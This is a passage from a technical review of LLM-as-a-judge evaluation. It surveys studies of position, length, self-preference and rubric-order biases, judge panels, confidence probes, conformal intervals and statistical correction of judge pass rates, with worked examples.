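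*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* offers some indirect evidence that the scale affects the score. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn had five judges pick random numbers, with nothing to grade, to find out which numbers each one favours. Prometheus 2 and Llama tended to pick the highest numbers, and some models favoured different numbers when the range changed. The researchers then made each judge less likely to give its favoured numbers when grading. For sentence similarity on a 0 to 5 scale, this raised Prometheus 2's Spearman correlation from 0.770 to 0.789, but it also raised the mean squared error from 1.55 to 1.73.

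Finer scores don't necessarily require a wider scale. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used a five-point scale because its method reads the probability of a single digit, which rules out a 10. The probability-weighted mean restored much of the lost detail. On a set of health questions, a seven-point scale did slightly worse than the five-point one, at 0.254 against 0.263.

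## Large audits of bias and consistency

Changing the rating scale can change a judge's score for the same response. A judge may also favour an answer because it comes first, because it is long or because the judge wrote it. To detect such a bias, researchers change one detail that shouldn't matter and check whether the verdict changes.

| Bias | What the judge favours | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The answer in a particular place | Show the same two answers in both orders |
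| Length | The longer answer, whatever it contains | Add filler to one answer |
| Self-preference | Its own answers, beyond what their quality deserves | Compare how often it passes its own faulty answers and equally faulty ones from other models |
| Rubric order | A score whose description comes at a particular point in the rubric | Shuffle the descriptions |
| Score labels | A score because of its label | Replace the digits with letters and keep the descriptions |

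The last two biases affect judges that score a single response. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) identified both, along with a bias from the score attached to a reference answer in the prompt.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest audit, collecting about 541,000 verdicts in March and April 2026. Their judges came from nine providers and ranged from Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All 21 judges compared pairs of answers, so the results apply only indirectly to judges that give scores.

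The pairs came from MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with expert votes), JudgeBench (350 pairs with one objectively correct answer) and RewardBench. In the agreement protocol, the researchers compared each judge's single verdict on a pair with the label. In the consistency protocol, each judge evaluated every pair three to five times in both orders. The bias audit also used both orders and recorded the answers' lengths. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and turned thinking off or kept it to a minimum, so the results may not hold for judges that think at length.

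On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between raw agreement and kappa ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points across the judges, and averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If people and judges use three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) equally often, they agree by chance a third of the time. An agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, well above the 0.48 that the paper reports for a typical judge. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement figures leave out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to an agreement of about 65%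 over all pairs, so roughly 20 points of the drop would come from including ties and 17 from correcting for chance.

RewardBench supports this explanation because its labels contain no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 95.6% of the labels. If the two labels are equally common, that should give a kappa of 0.91, and the paper reports 0.90.

The judges' ranking also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its tables show this one of 15. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all of them.

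Some of this movement is probably noise. Kappas on MT-Bench span only 0.135, so neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average, whereas kappas on JudgeBench span 0.604. The benchmarks also measure different things, since people's preferences don't always follow correctness. An MT-Bench result is therefore little help in choosing a judge for maths answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457), but on JudgeBench each does much better than the one before (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606).

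### Repeatable but biased

Suppose a judge always prefers the first answer. It compares answers X and Y to four questions, and X is better for the first two:

| Question | Better answer | X first, run 1 | X first, run 2 | Y first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X | Y |
| 2 | X | X | X | Y |
| 3 | Y | X | X | Y |
| 4 | Y | X | X | Y |

The judge gives the same verdicts in both runs with X first, so it is perfectly repeatable. But it always picks the first answer, so swapping the answers changes every verdict, and the judge is right only half the time. Norman and colleagues measure position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that go to the first answer over both orders. Here the share is 1, so the bias is 0.5, the maximum.

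Two of the real judges came closest to this pattern. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 between runs, and also the largest position bias, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. But high repeatability doesn't always come with bias. Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of 0.958 and a position bias of 0.004.

A low position bias can also hide inconsistent verdicts. If a judge favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in equally many others, these preferences cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, yet 18.1% of its verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the answers. This flip rate averaged 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, while for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

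The two measures seem inconsistent for the most biased judges. Without ties, position bias can't be more than half the flip rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash's flip rate was 12.2%, which would allow a bias of at most 0.061, about half the reported figure. Ties or differences between the protocols may explain the discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash's flip rate is only slightly worse than average, so the evidence that its bias is severe is weaker than the paper suggests.

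### Is length bias gone?

In the same audit, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has fallen substantially since 2023, though they caution that they used only one prompt and one measure.

Tests with filler are less reassuring. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added a fixed, harmless piece of text to answers and reported a length bias of 0.547 for the smallest of their eight judges and about 0.13 for the best ones. These figures are probably the share of verdicts that the filler changed. Both results can be right, because in ordinary pairs of answers, length goes together with detail, repetition and other qualities whose effects can cancel out in a correlation. Adding filler tests length bias more directly because it makes an answer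 longer without adding anything useful.

The direction of length bias also varies between models. In *Judging the Judges*, most of the models were biased toward longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 was biased toward shorter ones. An average over several judges could therefore show no length bias even if every judge had one.

### Judges that grade their own answers

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that rates its own answers highly may simply write good answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem with requirements that a program can check. These came from IFEval's constraints and LiveCodeBench's programming tests. The researchers looked only at requirements that an answer had failed and calculated

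ratio = share wrongly passed in the judge's own answers / share wrongly passed in unrelated models' answers.

A judge that passes 15% of the failures in its own answers and 10% of those in other models' answers has a ratio of 1.5.

On IFEval, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of 12 judges, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 judged 97% of all test results correctly.

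The ratio for GPT-5 probably overstates its self-preference. GPT-5 mostly fails hard tests, where mistakes are difficult to spot, while weaker models also fail easy ones. And if a model misinterpreted a problem when it wrote the code, it may repeat the error as a judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing a judge's verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts on wrong answers from an equally capable model. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty and the judge's quality, but the ratio doesn't adjust for either.

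Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they scored one. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced it but did not eliminate it. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, enough to reorder leading models.

The evidence is mixed on how well hiding the author's name prevents judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know the source. Labelling a contribution as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as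 another's lowered it, regardless of who had produced it.

The difference may come from the tasks. Chae and colleagues had models make selections instead of writing text, so there was no familiar writing style to influence a judge. A model may favor the style and reasoning of its own medical answers, whether or not the answers are labeled with its name.

### The order of the rubric

A judge that scores one answer at a time can't be biased by the order of answers, but the order of the score descriptions in the rubric could still affect it. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this on a five-point scale in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*. They arranged the five descriptions in ten different orders, so that each score appeared in each position twice. A judge that responded only to the descriptions would choose the same score in all ten orders, so each position would get exactly 20% of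 the choices.

The results for summaries from SummEval were:

| Judge | Chose the first position | Chose the last position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The same rubric order can raise one judge's scores and lower another's. Changing the order gave a different best answer for 15% to 41% of prompts, even though the shifts in score may look small when averaged over whole datasets. These changes in the best answer matter to anyone who uses the judge to select training data. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

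Averaging over the ten orders raised the correlation with human scores by up to 0.083, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias. Ten random orders worked about as well as the balanced set. Three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. A user can therefore get most of the benefit with three to five scoring runs instead of ten.

### Judges that see the answer's reasoning

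Seeing the reasoning behind an answer could let a judge check that reasoning for mistakes, but it could also persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten LLM judges mark answers as right or wrong, with and without seeing the reasoning of the model that wrote them. The judges wrote no reasoning of their own.

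The table covers 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of them correctly. The paper reports mistakes as shares of all answers, but the figures here are recalculated as shares of either the wrong answers or the right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed, answer only | Wrong answers passed, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
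|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weaker judges passed nearly everything once they saw the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude caught more of the wrong answers, but Claude also rejected almost half of the right ones. It may have treated a flaw in the reasoning as a flaw in the answer. Reasoning can persuade strong judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning, every judge passed more answers after seeing the reasoning.

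Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the beginning, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. The statements didn't affect whether the answer was correct, so the judge was reacting to how coherent the reasoning was.

A judge that accepts answers too readily can appear accurate on easy questions, where most answers are right. On GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were right, showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning raised its agreement with the correct verdicts from 75.2% to 94.6% because it passed 99% of the answers. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.2.

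### Replacing the judge or adding more

If these biases differ between judges, a better judge or a panel of several might reduce them. Yang and colleagues tried both approaches with four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, on four datasets.

Most upgrades to the judge did not clearly improve its accuracy. After correction for multiple tests, the only clear benefit came from moving from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up, which helped on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to fool judges, and on pairs from Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, this upgrade raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, a third dataset, the largest Qwen3 was no better than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). No MiniMax release differed from the previous one by more than 2.2 points. More accurate judges had less position bias. The flip rate on LLMBar fell from 32% for the smallest Qwen3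 to between 12% and 15% for MiniMax.

Panels rely on the other judges to outvote one judge's mistake, which works if mistakes are independent. Yang and colleagues use a beta-binomial model to allow for correlated mistakes. Each question has its own probability of a correct vote, drawn from a Beta(ps, (1 − p)s) distribution, where p is the judge's average accuracy and s = 1/ρ − 1. The correlation between errors, ρ, is close to 0 when votes are independent and 1 when all the votes on a question are always the same.

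For a judge with an accuracy of 70%, the model predicts:

| Votes | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.6% |

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic, since repeated samples from a single judge on LLMBar had a ρ of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3. Predictions that accounted for this correlation were typically within one percentage point of these panels' real accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were off by about eight or nine. Panels of different models also did worse than independence would predict, perhaps because some questions mislead most models.

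Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, which raised accuracy by up to 32 points when a weak judge debated a strong one. But the program recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't parse a judge's opening verdict, and it didn't log how often this happened, so some of the improvement may come from replacing unreadable verdicts with readable ones.

### Ten runs of one judge, and one run of three

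*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German benchmark for language models in public administration, made it possible to compare how much a judge's scores vary between runs with how much they differ from other judges' scores. The study had GPT-4o mini score each of 200 items per task ten times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. The scores still varied, because OpenAI's API doesn't guarantee identical output even with these settings. On a scale of 0 to 1, the standard deviation for a single item was about 0.05. Most of this variation cancelled out when the scores were averaged over all the items, and the 95% intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

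GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 then scored the same items. The standard deviation between judges was 0.10 to 0.22, two to four times the variation within one judge. Rerunning a single judge would therefore understate the uncertainty of a score.

The judges disagreed partly because some were consistently stricter than others. When scoring whether an answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score on 90% of items, because it accepted a causal link only if the source stated it explicitly. Human labels can be used to correct a constant difference in strictness. But a constant correction can't fix differences in how the judges ranked the items, and their average Spearman correlations were only between 0.43 and 0.68.

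A judge's average scores for whole models may agree better with human ratings. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with human ratings of how five models interpreted interviews with teachers. The judge's average scores followed the broad trend in the human ratings but differed considerably from them in size.

Dalerci and colleagues found no significant self-preference in any of their three judges. They had only 40 answers from each judge's own model for each measure, so they could have missed a moderate bias.

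### Scores that contradict the judge's own choices

A judge can also contradict itself by giving answer X a higher score than answer Y and then choosing Y when it compares the two. In *TrustJudge* (2025), Wang, Song and colleagues counted three kinds of contradiction: the judge chooses the answer it scored lower, declares a tie between answers with different scores, or picks a winner between answers with the same score. With scores from 1 to 5, GPT-4o contradicted itself on 28.0% of pairs.

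The researchers blame this mostly on the coarse scale, which can give two answers the same score even when the judge picks one over the other in a direct comparison. To fix this, they ask for a score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100. They then normalise the score distribution over the valid scores, take its mean and rescale it to the original range.

Comparisons can also be inconsistent. A judge may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which makes it impossible to rank the three. It may also call X and Y equal and Y and Z equal, but prefer X to Z. In Wang, Song and colleagues' tests, most of the inconsistencies involved ties like these.

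A common way of handling position bias creates many of the ties. The judge compares the answers in both orders, and the program records a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge instead adds up the probabilities of each outcome over the two orders and picks the outcome with the highest total:

| Outcome | X shown first | Y shown first | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is better | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Tie | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
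| Y is better | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In this example, X wins the first comparison and Y wins the second, so the usual method records a tie. TrustJudge chooses X because the judge was fairly confident in the first comparison and nearly undecided in the second.

The next table shows how often the judges contradicted themselves with each method. The middle column gives results for a plain probability-weighted sum, as in G-Eval. The last two columns give the share of five-answer sets whose comparisons contained at least one inconsistency.

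| Judge | Score contradictions, whole scores | Weighted sum | TrustJudge | Inconsistent sets, usual method | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

Most of the reduction in score contradictions comes from the weighted sum, and TrustJudge's additions contribute at most 1.6 points. GPT-4o still contradicts itself on more than a fifth of pairs, so the coarse scale explains only part of the problem. The method for comparisons improves consistency much more, and it also raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 78.7% to 81.5%.

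A version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason did far worse than the ordinary version, with score contradictions on 58.8% of pairs. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training on maths damaged its ability to judge. TrustJudge reduced the share of contradictory pairs only to 49.3%.

These rates don't distinguish a nearly consistent set of comparisons from a very inconsistent one. Feng and colleagues propose a finer measure, the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to allow a consistent ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, that number is one.

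### A reliability coefficient that measures the test

Most of these checks require repeated runs or labels. Educational testing offers coefficients that need neither, and researchers have begun to apply them to judges. KR-20, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, is one of the best known. It applies to tests with right-or-wrong items, and for a judge the items are the points on a checklist:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) · (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²),

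where K is the number of points, pⱼ is the share of answers that meet point j, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that meet one point tend to meet the others as well.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated KR-20 for Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. The model checked answers to science questions against ten-point checklists. Zhu had built the answers from those points, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, 4.72% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

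A perfect judge gets such a low KR-20 because every number in the calculation describes the answers. The answers met about 55% of the points on average, so each point contributes about 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.25, and the ten together contribute about 2.47. The correct totals had a standard deviation of 2.16, so their variance was 4.67. KR-20 is then 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about 0.52. Someone who read this value as the judge's reliability would reject a judge that never made a mistake.

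In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01, when all the answers were about equally good, to 0.68, when they differed widely. A judge with twice the error rate could get the same KR-20 if it graded a more varied set of answers.

The close match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 is partly a coincidence. If the judge's errors had been independent, they would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But the judge often made several errors on the same answer, which made the checklist points look more closely related and raised KR-20 again.

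Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects a point, which requires correct labels for at least some answers. Claude Haiku was too lenient, which KR-20 does not show. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Correlations with human scores depend on how much the answers vary in quality, so a judge's values of Pearson's r on different test sets aren't directly comparable.

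### Could a distance-aware loss help?

Training on squared error, as in RAFT, TRACT and REAL, aims to make the judge's mean score more accurate. That should reduce the contradictions between scores and choices that come from ties or imprecise scores. TrustJudge provides only indirect evidence for this, because it changed how scores are read from the judges without changing their training. Much of the benefit might come from reporting the mean, whatever loss the judge was trained with.

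Scoring each response separately removes two of the faults, whatever loss the judge was trained with. The judge can't favour the first of two answers when it sees only one, and it can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because numerical scores have an order.

Whether training with squared error reduces length bias, self-preference and sensitivity to rubric order depends on the training data. If long answers have scores that are too high, the judge learns to overrate long answers. If the scores are fair, the loss penalizes the bias, and it penalizes a two-point bias four times as much as a one-point bias. A judge that always sees the rubric in the same order during training is not penalized for relying on that order. Training it on shuffled rubrics with unchanged correct scores would add that penalty. Similarly, training it on wrong answers with persuasive reasoning and low scores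 would penalize it for overrating such answers.

The experiments on RAFT, TRACT and REAL described earlier measured agreement with reference scores and accuracy on pairs, which can't show whether the loss changed any of these biases. To test this directly, researchers could train two judges on the same data, one with cross-entropy and one with squared error, and report each judge's mean score. They could then add filler to the responses, shuffle the rubrics and compare how much each judge's scores change.

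## Correcting a judge's scores with human labels

Users who can't retrain a judge can still correct its scores. They need human scores for some of the responses it has graded, which show how far off the judge is.

### Predicting the human score from the judge's feedback

Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, use a small regression model for this. The judge writes feedback and a score as usual. The program then turns the feedback into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers from the judge's final layer that represents the text. The regression model predicts the human label from the embedding and the judge's own verdict. It has four variants:

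| Variant | Input besides the embedding | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares (LS) | The judge's score | A score, trained on squared error |
| Multinomial (MN) | The judge's probability for each score | The most probable score, trained with cross-entropy |
| Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) | The probability that the judge prefers the first of two responses | Which response is better |
| Two-headed BTL (BTL2) | The scores from two separate gradings | Which response is better |

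The LS variant computes

prediction = w · e + v · b + c,

where e is the embedding, b is the judge's score, and w, v and c come from training. Setting w and c to zero and v to 1 returns the original score, so with enough labels the correction shouldn't make the squared error worse.

The judges were Prometheus 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the four datasets, Summarize from Feedback (summaries rated from 1 to 7) and HelpSteer2, have human scores. The other two, Offset Bias and Nectar, contain pairs of responses with synthetic labels. The regression models were trained on a tenth of each training set: 859 summaries, 2,030 HelpSteer2 responses, 680 Offset Bias pairs and 8,390 Nectar pairs. Sahoo and colleagues report that the best variants still beat the original judges with a tenth as many labels, or 86 for the summaries.

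The table compares LS with the original judges and with judges fine-tuned on the same labels. The last column shows the error from giving every response the average human score. The paper doesn't report this error, so it is calculated here from the scores in the paper's confusion matrices.

| Mean squared error | Original judge | LS | Fine-tuned judge | Same score for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Prometheus 2 | 6.35 | 2.63 | 3.62 | 2.87 |
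| Summaries, Llama | 4.70 | 2.70 | 3.07 | 2.87 |
| HelpSteer2, Prometheus 2 | 2.23 | 1.43 | 2.13 | 1.56 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 2.19 | 1.37 | 2.16 | 1.56 |

LS has the lowest error in every row, but most of the improvement comes from learning what a typical score is. Giving every summary a 5.0 would achieve 93% of the improvement for Prometheus 2 and at least 77% in the other rows. All the original judges did worse than this constant score.

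The feedback contains some information that the score does not. On HelpSteer2, LS raised Prometheus 2's Pearson correlation from 0.197 to 0.295, which rescaling the score alone could not do. Fine-tuning reached 0.336. On the summaries, the correlation barely changed for Prometheus 2 and fell from 0.277 to 0.225 for Llama. The results on pairs were also mixed. BTL2 raised Llama's accuracy on Offset Bias from 61.5% to 80.0%, compared with 72.3% for fine-tuning. On Nectar, however, it reached only 63.5%, while the original judge got 71.0% by comparing the responses directly.

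The 2026 journal version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post Hoc Score Calibration*, also describes the regression models as competitive with TRACT. They are much faster to train than a fine-tuned judge. On HelpSteer2, preparing the embeddings and fitting LS took 1.3 minutes on one graphics card, while ordinary fine-tuning took 27. LS also worked about as well with embeddings from a small separate model, so it should work with judges available only through an API. Fine-tuning had a lower squared error than LS only on the summaries, when trained on the whole training set.

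### Errors that rescaling can and can't remove

The simplest corrections use only the judge's score. They are usually monotone, so a response with a higher raw score never ends up below one with a lower raw score. A monotone correction can remove a constant offset, stretch scores that are too close together or straighten a curved relationship between the judge's scores and the human labels.

A monotone correction can fully fix Judge A's scores in the first section's example, but not Judge B's. Judge A scored every response two points too high, so subtracting 2 makes all its scores correct. Judge B gave a 3 to a response that people scored 2, and a 2 to one that people scored 3. No monotone correction can put these two responses in the right order, and the best it can do is give both a 2.5.

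Judges' scores are often both offset from human scores and weakly correlated with them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B's scores were on average 23 points higher than people's, and their correlation with people's scores was 0.275. Subtracting 23 from each score would remove the average difference, but even the best linear correction would explain less than 8% of the variance in the human scores.

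Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a straight-line correction with a small neural network. The judge was artificial. Its scores were about 0.71 points too high on a scale of 1 to 5, with a curved distortion. The reference scores came from GPT-4. With 100 labels, both methods brought the average score to within 0.08 of the reference. With 1,500 labels, the average error was 0.320 for the network and 0.359 for the straight line. Morandi designed the distortion so that a straight line couldn't fit it, however many labels were used, so the network's advantage may be smaller with real judges. Neither method can change the order of the responses.

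Changing the order of the responses requires information besides the score. Suppose a judge adds a point to every long answer. A long answer that deserves a 3 and a short one that deserves a 4 both get a 4, so a correction based on the score alone treats them the same. A correction that also uses length can subtract the point from the long answer only. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* does this by modelling the gap between judge and human as a linear function of measurable features of the response. With six judges on BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena, this improved agreement with human ratings.

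### Probes for the judge's confidence

Human labels can also show when to distrust a judge. *Calibrating LLM Judges* uses them to train a linear probe, a small model that reads the judge's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The judge writes its reasoning, states its confidence and picks the better of two responses. The probe takes the activations for the last token, from a layer near the middle of the model, and predicts the probability that the verdict is correct. Its loss is the Brier score,

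loss = average of (q − y)²,

where q is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If verdicts of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when q is 0.7 for all of them.

The researchers trained the probe on thousands of labelled pairs from PPE, which covers both human preferences and answers with checkable correctness. They compared it with the judge's stated confidence and with repeated sampling, where the confidence is the share of ten verdicts that agree with the majority. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping verdicts by confidence:

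| Judge and test set | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, PPE Preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE Correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE Preference | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
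| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe needs only one run of the judge, so it uses about a tenth as much compute as sampling ten verdicts. It was usually the best calibrated, including on JudgeBench, which was not in its training data. On RewardBench, where the judges are more accurate, its confidence estimates were too low.

A probe can be well calibrated without being able to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. If it always gave the judge's average accuracy as its confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding mistakes. On JudgeBench, the chance that a correct verdict got a higher confidence than a wrong one was 58.1% with the Llama probe and 58.0% with Llama's stated confidence. For Qwen, the figures were 71.2% and 69.2%. The probe's main advantage on JudgeBench was therefore probably a more realistic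 overall level of confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence with the same labels might provide much of that benefit, but only the probe used labels in the main comparisons.

A probe requires access to the judge's activations, and users may have to train a new one whenever the judge changes. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) applies a related idea to numerical scores, training a separate model for each judge, task and criterion to predict whether the judge's score will fall within a set distance of a human's.

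### Score intervals and abstention

Another way to express uncertainty is to report an interval, such as 3 to 5, that should contain the human score 90% of the time. Conformal prediction builds such intervals from labelled examples. In its simplest form, it takes 99 responses scored by both people and the judge and sorts the gaps between the two scores by size. If the 90th smallest gap is 1.2 and the judge gives a new response a 3.7, the interval is 2.5 to 4.9. The intervals should still contain the human score 90% of the time when the judge is poor, but they will be wide.

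*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested nine conformal methods with three judges on summaries and reasoning tasks. These methods use the model's outputs for the possible scores, so the judge only has to run once. Human ratings are whole numbers, so the researchers also adjusted the ends of the intervals to match the rating scale, which improved coverage. In the example, widening the interval to whole scores gives 2 to 5, which rules out only a 1. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to several judges, each with its own interval.

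The 90% coverage is an average over all responses. The intervals could contain the human score for 98% of easy responses but only 60% of hard ones, so a user can't assume 90% coverage for the cases that matter most.

A judge can also abstain and leave uncertain cases to people. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) grade students' short science answers ten times each. The program accepted a grade only if enough of the ten runs agreed:

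| Labels | Required agreement | Answers graded | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two | 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five | 95% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With ten runs, 95% agreement means all ten gave the same grade. Even then, with five labels, more than a third of the grades were wrong. The stricter rule withdrew another 39% of the answers, and these figures imply that the model had graded about 53% of those correctly. Disagreement between runs is only a weak sign of an error, because the model often repeats the same mistake. The five labels are categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", so the results may differ for a numerical scale.

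Dadkhahi and colleagues use a small labelled set to learn how much a given split of votes, including votes for a tie, should count.

Abstaining can also make a judge's average score differ from the average over all answers, because the answers it still scores are the easier ones to grade. A benchmark has to include the human grades for the answers the judge skipped.

### Correcting a whole evaluation

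Often only the average matters, such as the share of a model's responses that are acceptable. This average can be corrected without knowing which individual verdicts are wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It requires the judge's sensitivity, the share of good responses it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad responses it fails:

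corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 700 of 1,000 responses. People label a separate random sample of 200 responses, and the judge grades those too. It passes 108 of the 120 that people consider good and fails 48 of the 80 they consider bad, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.6. The corrected pass rate is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. This matches the judge's original count, since 600 good and 400 bad responses would produce 540 correct passes and 160 wrong ones, or 700 in total.

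The interval has to include the uncertainty in the two error rates. With θ for the corrected rate, p for the raw rate, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, the variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of responses that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good responses. In the example, this gives a 95% interval of 48% to 72%. The raw rate's interval, 67% to 73%, is much narrower and doesn't contain the corrected estimate. Having the judge grade more responses would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

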